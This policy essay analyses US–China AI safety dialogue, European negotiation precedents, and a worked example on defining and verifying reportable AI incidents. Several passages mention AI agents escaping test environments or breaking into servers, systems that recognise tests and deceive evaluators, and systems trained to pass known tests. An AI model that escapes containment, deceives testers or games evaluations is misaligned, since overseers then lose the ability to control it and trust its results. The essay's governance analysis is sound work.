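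Trade explains the timing of the AI talks. Officials fitted them into a trade round in September and planned the next round around a summit, and the same people led both negotiations. It is harder to show that either side made concessions in return for the other's cooperation on AI. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety three days later. If China had been offering safety talks in return for chips, it had received nothing by then. But the two governments still have to settle the future of their tariff truce and proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. They will probably do so when Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December, and each has reason to stay on friendly terms until then.

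Chinese state media and commentators offered a different account before the September summit, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). But Trump had agreed to talk two months before those partnerships, so they can't explain why he agreed. The shrinking American lead is a more plausible reason. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 15% on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in the autumn. A government that expects to lose its lead has more reason to discuss restraint, just as the Soviet Union found limits easier to accept once it had caught up in missiles.

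There is very little evidence that either government persuaded the other. Rubio said that "we've heard their perspective, they've heard ours", which describes an exchange of reasons but not whether either side changed its mind. No official has publicly conceded a point. Parties who have persuaded each other also tend to describe the result in similar terms, and the two governments do not agree on what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced both leaders had chosen "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept to "artificial intelligence". Technical talks leave no public minutes, though, so officials may have learned more from each other than they have admitted.

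### The unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials had been working on these subjects well before Bessent's proposal. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 with senior computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their abilities. In Venice that September, the group asked states to create authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for red lines that governments could verify.

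Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul listed deception and self-replication among the most serious dangers and, like the scientists, referred to explicit human approval. This resemblance to part of the Beijing text is weak evidence of influence, because the officials who drafted the Seoul statement could have taken the same ideas from published research. China, which the scientists may have most hoped to influence, did not sign in Seoul. The Venice proposal described something similar to the incident channel two years earlier, but neither government has cited it, and Cold War hotlines are a more obvious model.

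A narrower dialogue, on AI and national security, began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it at first. Participants discussed how to keep humans in control of military AI and worked on a shared glossary of terms. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former White House officials, draw on seven years of these meetings in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). They discuss worries the two countries share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

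The Lima statement on nuclear weapons comes closest of any official text to this dialogue's subject, but its most direct source is probably the promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The meetings at Brookings and Tsinghua may have helped Chinese officials see that promise as harmless, but no public document shows that they did. As with the Soviet scientists and missile defence, there is little record of what the experts told their leaders.

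The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also held two unofficial meetings in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The meetings produced no public text.

The dialogues have more visibly affected who can explain an official proposal at home. When Bessent suggested the alert system, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that runs the exchange with Brookings, defended it in public. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries would not need to trust each other first, because the system rested on "the existence of shared vulnerabilities". An American idea probably sounds more acceptable in Beijing from him than from an American. But he can do little without permission from above. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, stressed in October that the official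 dialogue mattered because it gave the Chinese side a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Facts, assurance and trade

One way to judge what argument can achieve is to suppose that both governments accept the same facts and ask what they would still dispute. If they would dispute nothing, evidence can settle the issue. If each would agree to a commitment but fears that the other will cheat, they also need a way to know whether the other side is complying. If they would still want opposite things, one of them has to give something up and will expect something in return.

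| Issue | What it mainly needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI incidents are dangerous | Shared facts | Developers in both countries have lost control of systems in tests |
| How to test and contain a system | Shared facts | Both need methods that work, though results reveal abilities |
| Whether a break-in was an accident | Assurance | An attacker would also call it an accident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Assurance | Outsiders cannot see how a weapon reaches a decision |
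| Real limits on military AI | Trade, then assurance | A limit takes away a possible advantage |
| Copying of models | Some shared facts, then trade | One side's loss is the other's gain |
| Chip controls | Trade | Each side understands the other's aim and opposes it |

Argument has the best prospects on incidents and testing, because both governments already face the danger and would only have to change their beliefs about it, not their goals. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested at the October event that experts from both countries compare methods for building test environments that models cannot escape and for testing models that can tell when they are being tested. Moonshot and OpenAI have both had trouble with containment, so engineers in each country could learn from the other's failures. Chan proposed starting by sharing limited information about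 incidents, some of it already public, and sharing more as trust grows.

Assurance is harder because each government fears the other's lead more than it fears most accidents. In the same essay in which he asked for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. Chinese officials see an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, according to the consultant George Chen. As in the race-or-restrain example, two governments that agree about a danger can both keep racing if neither can tell whether the other has stopped. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at a research institute in Washington, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He said the two sides saw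 the risks differently and lacked the data to negotiate arms control, and he preferred to start with standards and guidelines.

The dispute over chip controls is a conflict of interest that both sides understand well. The United States wants to keep Chinese companies from getting the most powerful chips, and China objects to measures that would prevent it from catching up. Bessent said that the H200, a chip from Nvidia's second tier, was still the best one China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. A Chinese official could accept every American argument about the dangers of AI and still want better chips. The dangers might even be a reason to want them more, since a country needs computing power to test models as well as to build them.

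The dispute over copying is partly factual. In distillation, a company sends a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do this, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. American developers hold records that could show who asked what, and the two governments could in principle examine them together. But even if they agreed on what the records show, they could still disagree about whether Chinese companies should stop, and stopping would mainly benefit those companies' American rivals.

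An exchange of chips for an end to copying would be hard to agree, even though each side has what the other wants. China can hardly offer to stop something it says its companies are not doing. The United States has justified its chip controls on national security grounds, and trading exemptions would weaken that case. An agreement would need to let both sides save face, for example through new rules on misuse that each country applies to its own companies without admitting anything about the past.

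Holding the safety talks inside a trade negotiation makes such exchanges easier, but it makes persuasion harder. A Chinese delegate may take an American warning about dangerous models as another reason to deny China chips, and an American delegate may take a Chinese appeal for cooperation as a request for chips. The transatlantic talks on GM crops had the same problem, because European officials had reason to suspect that any scientific agreement would serve American exporters.

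Only some commitments on military use are likely to require bargaining. The promise to keep a human involved requires little of either country while it stays vague, so they could make it without a trade. If they tried to ban a type of weapon that one of them was about to build, that country would probably ask for a concession elsewhere, much as the Soviet Union and the United States linked limits on missile defences to limits on offensive missiles.

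### Do the talks buy time or leak secrets?

American sceptics worry that China could use the talks to catch up. They argue that a government that is behind gains from any talks that make its rival hesitate, even without an agreement. The figures from Bloomberg Intelligence show how much the gap can shrink in a few months. Recent history also supports the sceptics, since the German Marshall Fund says that recent talks between the two countries have produced little except frustration.

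So far, the talks have given China very little time to catch up. The two governments have not agreed to slow down, and the United States tightened its chip controls while the dialogue was supposed to be under way. Most of the gap had closed before the first session in September. The objection that talks give China time would be much stronger against a joint pause that one side could secretly break.

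The danger of leaks is more serious, because incident reports can expose a system's weaknesses and test results can reveal its abilities. Chan's selective sharing would limit the damage, since governments could begin with incidents that newspapers have already described. But they would learn less that way, and an official who shares only what is public gives the other side little reason to reciprocate.

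Some former American officials think talks are worth holding for the information they provide. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event in July that talks were "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it". Given her former job, she is unlikely to be naive about technology leaks. Her argument is a good one for Americans, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they conclude that the Americans are there to look for weaknesses, they will send careful people with prepared statements, and neither side will learn much about the other or change its mind.

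## How should talks on frontier AI risk be designed?

Organisers of talks on frontier AI have to decide who may listen, whose expertise counts, which countries take part and what they discuss first. A bad arrangement can keep rivals from discovering goals they already share, though no arrangement will create such goals. Much of the research on these choices comes from Europe, where the negotiators knew one another well and did not see one another as military threats.

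### Private or public

Elster thinks an audience improves arguments even when the speakers are selfish. A minister can hardly say in public that she wants a rule because it will enrich her country's companies. She has to claim that it serves everyone, which other delegates can then test. She also has to stay consistent and plausible. If the principle she cites suits her country too perfectly, the other delegates will doubt that she holds it for its own sake.

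In *Why Comply?* (2001), Jeffrey Checkel compares how Germany and Ukraine responded to new European norms on citizenship and minority rights. He finds that persuasion explains more of the response in Ukraine, a new state with centralised institutions and many inexperienced officials, while calculation explains more in Germany. He also argues that public debate mostly produces ritual speeches, and that persuasion works best in private because reconsidering a position in front of an audience carries considerable risk.

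David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) models the choice between public and private talks as a game in which voters can't be sure that their negotiator shares their interests. If they watch the talks, she has reason to take a hard line to prove her loyalty, even when she knows a compromise would serve them better. If they see only the result, she can compromise, but they lose a chance to catch her serving somebody else. Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes about opening parliaments to the public and in a more recent one about the EU's Council of Ministers. In a related model, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, public talks make unskilled negotiators more aggressive because they want to look skilled. Both models are about bargaining, so they give a reason for privacy but don't show that it makes negotiators more likely to change their minds.

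Privacy can also harm those left out of the talks. At the WTO, states first try to settle trade disputes in private consultations, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this lets them strike deals at other countries' expense. In a laboratory experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, described in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, competing players used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters made all messages public, the players competed less and the results were more equal.

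Ulbert and colleagues found cases where privacy helped and cases where publicity did. They conclude that privacy helps when governments arrive with firm preferences but would still rather cooperate than not. At EU summits, for instance, leaders hold private "confession talks" in which they can think aloud about what they might accept. Publicity helps when the audience must consent and much of it is still undecided, as with a jury. If speakers already know what their listeners want to hear, they say it. These conditions are plausible, but the team usually could not tell whether delegates behind closed doors were arguing or bargaining.

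The first technical exchanges should probably be private, because an engineer who publicly admits that her country's safety test missed something may not be sent to the next meeting. Governments should then publish their conclusions and reasoning, without the sensitive details, so that others can object and hold them to what they said. The plan fails if they never publish. The American and Chinese governments have kept their AI dialogue so private that outsiders cannot tell what either side has accepted.

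### One question at two European conferences

The European Union ran something close to an experiment when two very different conferences considered whether it should have a single legal personality, meaning that it could act as one party in law, for example by signing a treaty. The older European Communities could do this, but governments had never explicitly given the same status to the Union built around them in 1992. Kleine and Risse (2007), in *Constitutional Talk*, compare the two conferences, an ordinary treaty conference in 1996 and 1997 and the European Convention of 2002 and 2003.

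At the treaty conference, diplomats met behind closed doors and any government could block a change. Britain, France and Denmark feared that a merger would gradually move foreign policy and policing from governments to the common institutions. Jean-Claude Piris, the chief lawyer of the governments' own Council, explained in writing that a merger would not change the division of powers. Britain and France then said that a merger would cause trouble when they had to ratify it. The governments finally deleted some obsolete articles and renumbered the rest.

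The European Convention had just over a hundred full members, most of them national or European parliamentarians. They sat in alphabetical order instead of by country or institution. The chairman, former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, said they would decide by consensus but never defined the term, so members could not tell whether an objection was enough to stop a proposal. Members spent the first months only listening to one another's ideas about Europe. *Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention* (Kleine and Risse, 2005) notes that the representative of the German federal states used his first speech to demand a list of who held which powers. Other members thought the demand inappropriate because he had not connected it to any common good.

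A working group of 28 took up legal personality in June 2002 under Giuliano Amato, a former Italian prime minister and constitutional lawyer. Piris made the same case that had failed in 1996, but this time participants described his statement as a turning point. Only one member objected in a first informal vote, and by October the group had recommended a single legal personality and a single treaty. Kleine and Risse attribute the different outcome to the members' mixed loyalties, the openness of the proceedings and Amato's leadership.

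Openness is the least convincing of these explanations, because the working group did not publish its discussions, although outsiders sometimes sat in. It looks more like a fairly private group that succeeded inside a public process. Politics had also changed in Britain, which had a Conservative government for most of the first conference and a Labour one during the Convention. France is a better comparison, since Jacques Chirac was president both times, but he had begun talking about a European constitution in 2000, before the Convention. The Convention could also only make recommendations, so agreeing to its text committed governments to less.

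The Convention did worse on questions of power. Another of its working groups could not agree to propose majority voting on foreign policy. Paul Magnette and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, whose work Kleine and Risse discuss, think argument mattered mainly in simplifying the treaties, which governments felt less strongly about, and that bargaining returned on the crucial issues. Defining an AI incident is more like the question of legal personality, while capping training is more like the question of majority voting on foreign policy.

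French and Dutch voters rejected the resulting constitution in spring 2005 (König and Slapin 2006, *From Unanimity to Consensus*). According to Fossum, in *European Constitutional Avoidance*, Moravcsik concluded that the attempt to win legitimacy through wider participation had been "doomed to failure". But the single legal personality survived and has been law since 2009. Persuading delegates was enough to save this technical reform, but not to win public acceptance of a constitution.

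AI talks could copy the listening phase and the trusted chair. It would be harder to leave consensus undefined, because the United States and China each know that nothing important can happen without them.

### When delegates really debate

Arne Niemann looked for genuine debate in a more ordinary setting, the EU's internal talks about a WTO agreement on telecommunications. *Beyond Problem-Solving and Bargaining* (2006) gives five conditions that favour such debate: the negotiators share a background of experience and assumptions, they are uncertain, the subject is technical or complex, persuasive individuals are present, and the matter is not very politicised.

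Talks on AI safety easily meet the conditions about uncertainty and complexity but mostly fail the first and the last. Niemann (2004) notes that a shared background is especially well developed in the EU, whose officials meet constantly. American and Chinese officials, by contrast, have held only a few rounds of AI talks. Specialists who test models have more in common with one another than their ministers do, so they are the most likely to have a real debate.

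Niemann also found that debate was most likely before formal negotiations and among diplomats, and that agreements reached this way tended to last longer. But a delegate who debates sincerely is vulnerable to one who only pretends to. If Arden's engineers explain how a system escaped while Belmar's only take notes, Arden gives away information and gets none in return. The two sides can limit this risk by exchanging cases of similar value one at a time, with each side free to stop if the other sends only trivial ones. This exchange is a form of bargaining, but it may make sincere debate safe.

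### Whom would both capitals believe?

Knowledge brokers need credibility, and Ulbert and colleagues found that they gain it in several ways. Some hold an official position that makes them the natural source, as the ILO's staff did on child labour. Others, like the Red Cross on landmines, have to establish themselves first. No existing body is credible on frontier AI in both Washington and Beijing. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, and an American-led body would likewise lack credibility in China.

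| What makes a broker credible | Earlier example | What an AI body would need |
|---|---|---|
| A method that others can check | Seismologists tried out a monitoring network before governments agreed on a test ban | Tests that laboratories in both countries can repeat |
| A neutral position | The ILO's staff served all its members | American and Chinese experts with equal say, and a budget that neither country controls |
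| A record of service | The Red Cross had more than a century of work in wars | Several years of small, useful and accurate reports |
| Consistency | American delegates lost trust in the criminal court talks by behaving inconsistently | The same findings for both capitals, including unwelcome ones |

There is strong evidence that credibility matters, but Piris's experience shows that credibility is not enough. He had the same expertise and made much the same case at both conferences, but negotiators listened only at the second. An AI body would therefore need a guaranteed place in the talks, for example through a rule that negotiators must answer its findings in writing.

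It would also need information from companies in both countries. A small staff could examine the companies' systems in secure rooms and report only agreed kinds of findings. A neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland could host it.

The body could lose a government's trust through a single leak or biased finding. Like the climate panel, it might have to avoid many disputed questions to look neutral. It could say whether a test is reliable and how often a safeguard fails. But if it recommended a cap on training, a government that disliked the cap would start to question its tests as well.

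### Who should take part

A coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Kenya, could write a strong AI treaty quickly and win allies at regional conferences, as supporters of the International Criminal Court did. But the treaty would bind few of the companies that build the most capable systems.

A coalition with large markets could still influence those companies by requiring incident reports from anyone who sells there. That would be bargaining, and companies might report only on the systems they sell, even though the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses only internally.

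The alternative is to start with the United States and China, which host nearly all frontier developers. Any rule they adopted would apply where it mattered most, and two delegations can discuss details that two hundred cannot. But two rivals negotiating alone don't need a third party's consent. Ulbert and colleagues suspected that arguing works better with more states present, because undecided states can act as judges, but they studied only multilateral talks and so could not test the idea. Two rivals can also agree on terms that suit them both and harm everyone else, such as exempting their own military systems from all reporting.

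A reasonable compromise is for the two main hosts to do the first technical work with perhaps five or six other countries present. Some of these should have laboratories that can repeat the tests, and some should be countries that mainly use AI systems built elsewhere. A diplomat from a small state could chair, since delegates often see small states as more neutral. The wider UN dialogue could then examine the draft in public before governments adopt it.

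Other countries might see the draft as final and the dialogue as a formality. Aneja and Gupta propose recurring regional meetings with the mandate and resources to shape the agenda, and formal ways to bring evidence from affected communities into it. A hospital in Lusaka that had noticed an AI system giving dangerous advice, for example, could then add its case to those the experts were discussing. The two hosts could still ignore the case, but they would have to do so publicly.

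### Facts and fairness before shares

If negotiators first agree on the problem, they can appeal to that agreement when they divide the burdens. According to Ulbert and colleagues, much of the decisive arguing happens at this early stage, when the parties define the problem and settle the principles.

The climate talks show that governments can also get stuck on fairness for decades. To reduce that risk, AI negotiators could agree on principles for one small task at a time. Suppose a joint testing body needs $100 million a year. One principle is that those who create the risk should pay. If countries paid according to their share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the United States would pay about $75 million and China about $15 million. Another principle is that countries should pay according to what they can afford. On the scale that the UN uses for its regular budget,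 the United States would pay about $22 million and China about $20 million. The United States will prefer the second principle and China the first, but the sums are small enough for negotiators to choose one, or a mixture, without calling on ministers.

Talks should address verification after the facts and the principles, because nobody can check compliance with a rule before knowing what it forbids. Experts can start developing verification methods earlier, so that the methods are ready when governments need them.

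Some scholars have proposed completely separating talks into one phase for arguing about rules and another for bargaining over shares. Ulbert and colleagues doubt this because they found arguing and bargaining mixed at every stage. Complete separation would also let negotiators forget what experts had told them and leave them unprepared for new data, as in the test-ban talks after 1958.

Two practices would keep the stages connected. First, some of the experts should stay on as advisers during the bargaining. Second, negotiators should record which finding each clause rests on, so that if the finding changes, that clause comes up for review and the rest of the treaty stays in place. A government that regrets a clause will look for a study that undermines it, so only the trusted body should be able to declare that a finding has changed.

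### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments could decide now what they will do if certain evidence appears later. It is easier to choose a fair response to a test result before anyone knows whose company will fail. But a reluctant government can always find an expert who doubts the evidence, which was Parson's objection to triggers in the ozone talks.

A trigger with several steps reduces this problem. Suppose laboratories in Arden and Belmar each run the test from the race-or-restrain example on the same 100 AI systems, 20 of which are hazardous. The test has a 90% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate, and the two laboratories' errors are independent.

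| Rule | Systems caught by the rule | Of these, really hazardous | Hazardous systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one laboratory raises an alarm | 61 | 20 | Almost none |
| Both laboratories raise an alarm | 23 | 16 | 4 |

Acting on a single alarm would catch nearly every hazardous system, but two-thirds of the systems caught would be harmless. Waiting for both alarms would avoid most of those false alarms but let four hazardous systems through. It would also give each government a veto, because a laboratory under pressure could report that it had found nothing.

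Arden and Belmar could therefore make the response to one alarm less disruptive than the response to two. After one alarm, the trusted body would repeat the test within two weeks. The developer would have to suspend the system's release if the repeat test confirmed that alarm, or if both laboratories raised one. Neither government could then prevent a suspension just by stopping its own laboratory from raising an alarm.

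The two laboratories' errors would not be fully independent, since both would probably use similar methods, and a system that recognised a test could deceive them both. Developers may also train a system to pass a known test without making it safer, so the trusted body would have to replace the tests regularly.

A trigger is harder to ignore if its consequence takes effect by default. At the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing state can now escape a ruling by appealing it. A great power will respect a default only as long as it values the system as a whole.

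### A worked example: what counts as a reportable incident?

The United States and China have agreed to an incident channel but have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Arden and Belmar can show how governments might settle this.

The talks begin with cases instead of definitions. The trusted body prepares 40 short descriptions of things that have gone wrong or plausibly could, with company names and technical recipes removed. Officials and engineers from each country separately sort these into cases a government should report and cases it need not.

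| Test case | Arden | Belmar | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's server | Report | Report | None |
| An agent leaves its test environment, but a second barrier stops it | Report | Ignore | Whether a near miss counts |
| A medical chatbot gives hundreds of patients a wrong dose | Ignore | Report | Whether ordinary errors count if they are serious enough |
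| A military system mistakes a ferry for a warship in an exercise | Ignore | Ignore | None, because both want to keep such cases secret |

In the first round, the two sides agree on 26 of the 40 cases, or 65%. If each had marked half the cases at random, they would have agreed on about 20, so their result is only 30% of the way from chance to full agreement.

The two groups then meet in private and explain their choices. Belmar's engineers had ignored near misses because including them would create too much paperwork. Arden's engineers point out that airlines learn a lot from near misses, and that the second barrier in this case worked only because somebody had installed it the week before. Belmar's side agrees to include near misses in which an agent got past at least one barrier. Arden's side accepts that a wrong dose matters as much to a patient as a break-in, and agrees to include errors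 that seriously injure people in more than one country.

The participants write a draft from these reasons. Under the draft, an incident is reportable if an AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer, gets past a barrier meant to contain it, or seriously injures people in more than one country. To test the wording, the trusted body gives 40 new cases to officials who were not at the meeting. The officials agree on 34, or 85%, which is 70% of the way from chance to full agreement. The results on new cases show that the draft has made the rule clearer and that the participants were not just remembering their earlier answers. The written choices from the first round also give researchers a record of each side's views before the discussion.

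The delegates still have to decide who reports an incident. If a system built in Belmar enters a hospital network in Arden, the hospital may notice first, but only the developer knows why it happened. The delegates agree that whoever discovers an incident sends the first notice and the developer's government explains the cause. This means more work for the country with more developers, which both sides consider fair because that country also earns more from them.

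Arden and Belmar bargain over deadlines first. Arden still wants three days and Belmar thirty. They agree on a short notice within three days, covering what happened and whether it is still going on, and a full report within thirty. Belmar accepts the shorter deadline after Arden offers to pay for a shared reporting system. Neither side will include military systems, and no argument about patient safety is likely to change that. They write the exclusion into the text so that nobody mistakes a lack of military accident reports for a good safety record.

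Then they turn to verification. Each company keeps a log of what its agents do and sends the trusted body a digital fingerprint of the log every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changes the log, the two will no longer match. A match does not prove that the company recorded everything.

The trusted body looks for missing reports by comparing two independent lists. Belmar reports 30 incidents in a year. Hospitals, security companies and other governments find 20 incidents involving Belmar's systems, and 12 of these are among the 30, so Belmar reported 60% of the incidents that others found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50, and Belmar left out about 20.

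This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 incidents, and Belmar's true reporting rate could easily be 40% or 80%. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice an incident that stayed inside a laboratory, so the real total may be higher. Arden and Belmar therefore agree to respond to a low rate with questions before penalties. If the estimate falls below half for two years running, the trusted body may examine the logs of companies it chooses.

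The plan could go wrong in several ways. A company that monitors its systems carelessly finds fewer incidents and looks safer, so a government should not punish a company merely for reporting many. International aviation has a similar rule, under which investigators look for causes rather than assign blame. The companies could also hide incidents from their own governments. A definition based on past cases may miss a new kind of accident, so the two sides would have to repeat the sorting exercise every year with new cases.

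### Delay, excuses and leaks

A fair objection is that this would take too long, since AI systems improve within months and a definition of today's incidents may be out of date before anyone signs it. But careful argument can be quick. Amato's group took about four months to settle a question that had divided governments for a decade. Making its answer law took another seven years, so ratification is the greater risk of delay. Arden and Belmar could put their draft into use through an exchange of letters as soon as officials had tested it, and leave the treaty for later. If the experts had no draft after six months, a rougher definition could apply in the meantime.

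This answer works for incident reports and testing, but less well for a danger that may arrive within the first year of talks. A government with good reason to expect a disaster soon should use whatever bargaining power it has rather than wait to convince the other side.

Talks can also give governments an excuse to do nothing. A minister asked about a dangerous model can point to the dialogue and say that experts are studying the matter. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the UN dialogue separate questions that still need discussion from harms researchers have already documented. They want mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits for the documented harms.

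Organisers can make it harder for governments to use further study as an excuse for delay by attaching a decision to every study. Before the experts begin, each government would state publicly which results would change its policy and by what date it would respond. A government could name a standard of proof that nobody can meet, but critics could then attack that specific standard. If it refused to name any result, other governments would know that more evidence was unlikely to change its position and that they should bargain with it instead. None of this forces a government to act. Talks that produce no decision by the agreed date should lose their funding or get a new mandate.

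Leaks are the hardest problem, since incident reports and test results can help an attacker or a rival. The two sides can reduce the danger by reporting what happened separately from how it was done. In a first notice, they could report that an AI agent had crossed two barriers and reached a hospital's network, but leave out the flaw the agent used. If the flaw threatened others, the developer would send the details only to the people who could repair it.

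Tests of whether a system helps people make biological weapons need stricter rules. Experts in each country could run the tests separately, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, and exchange only a grade, such as whether the system gave a beginner substantial help. The other side could not fully check this grade, so it would have to rely on the trusted body to repeat a few of the tests. Some information should not be exchanged at all, even if that leaves the two governments less sure of each other.
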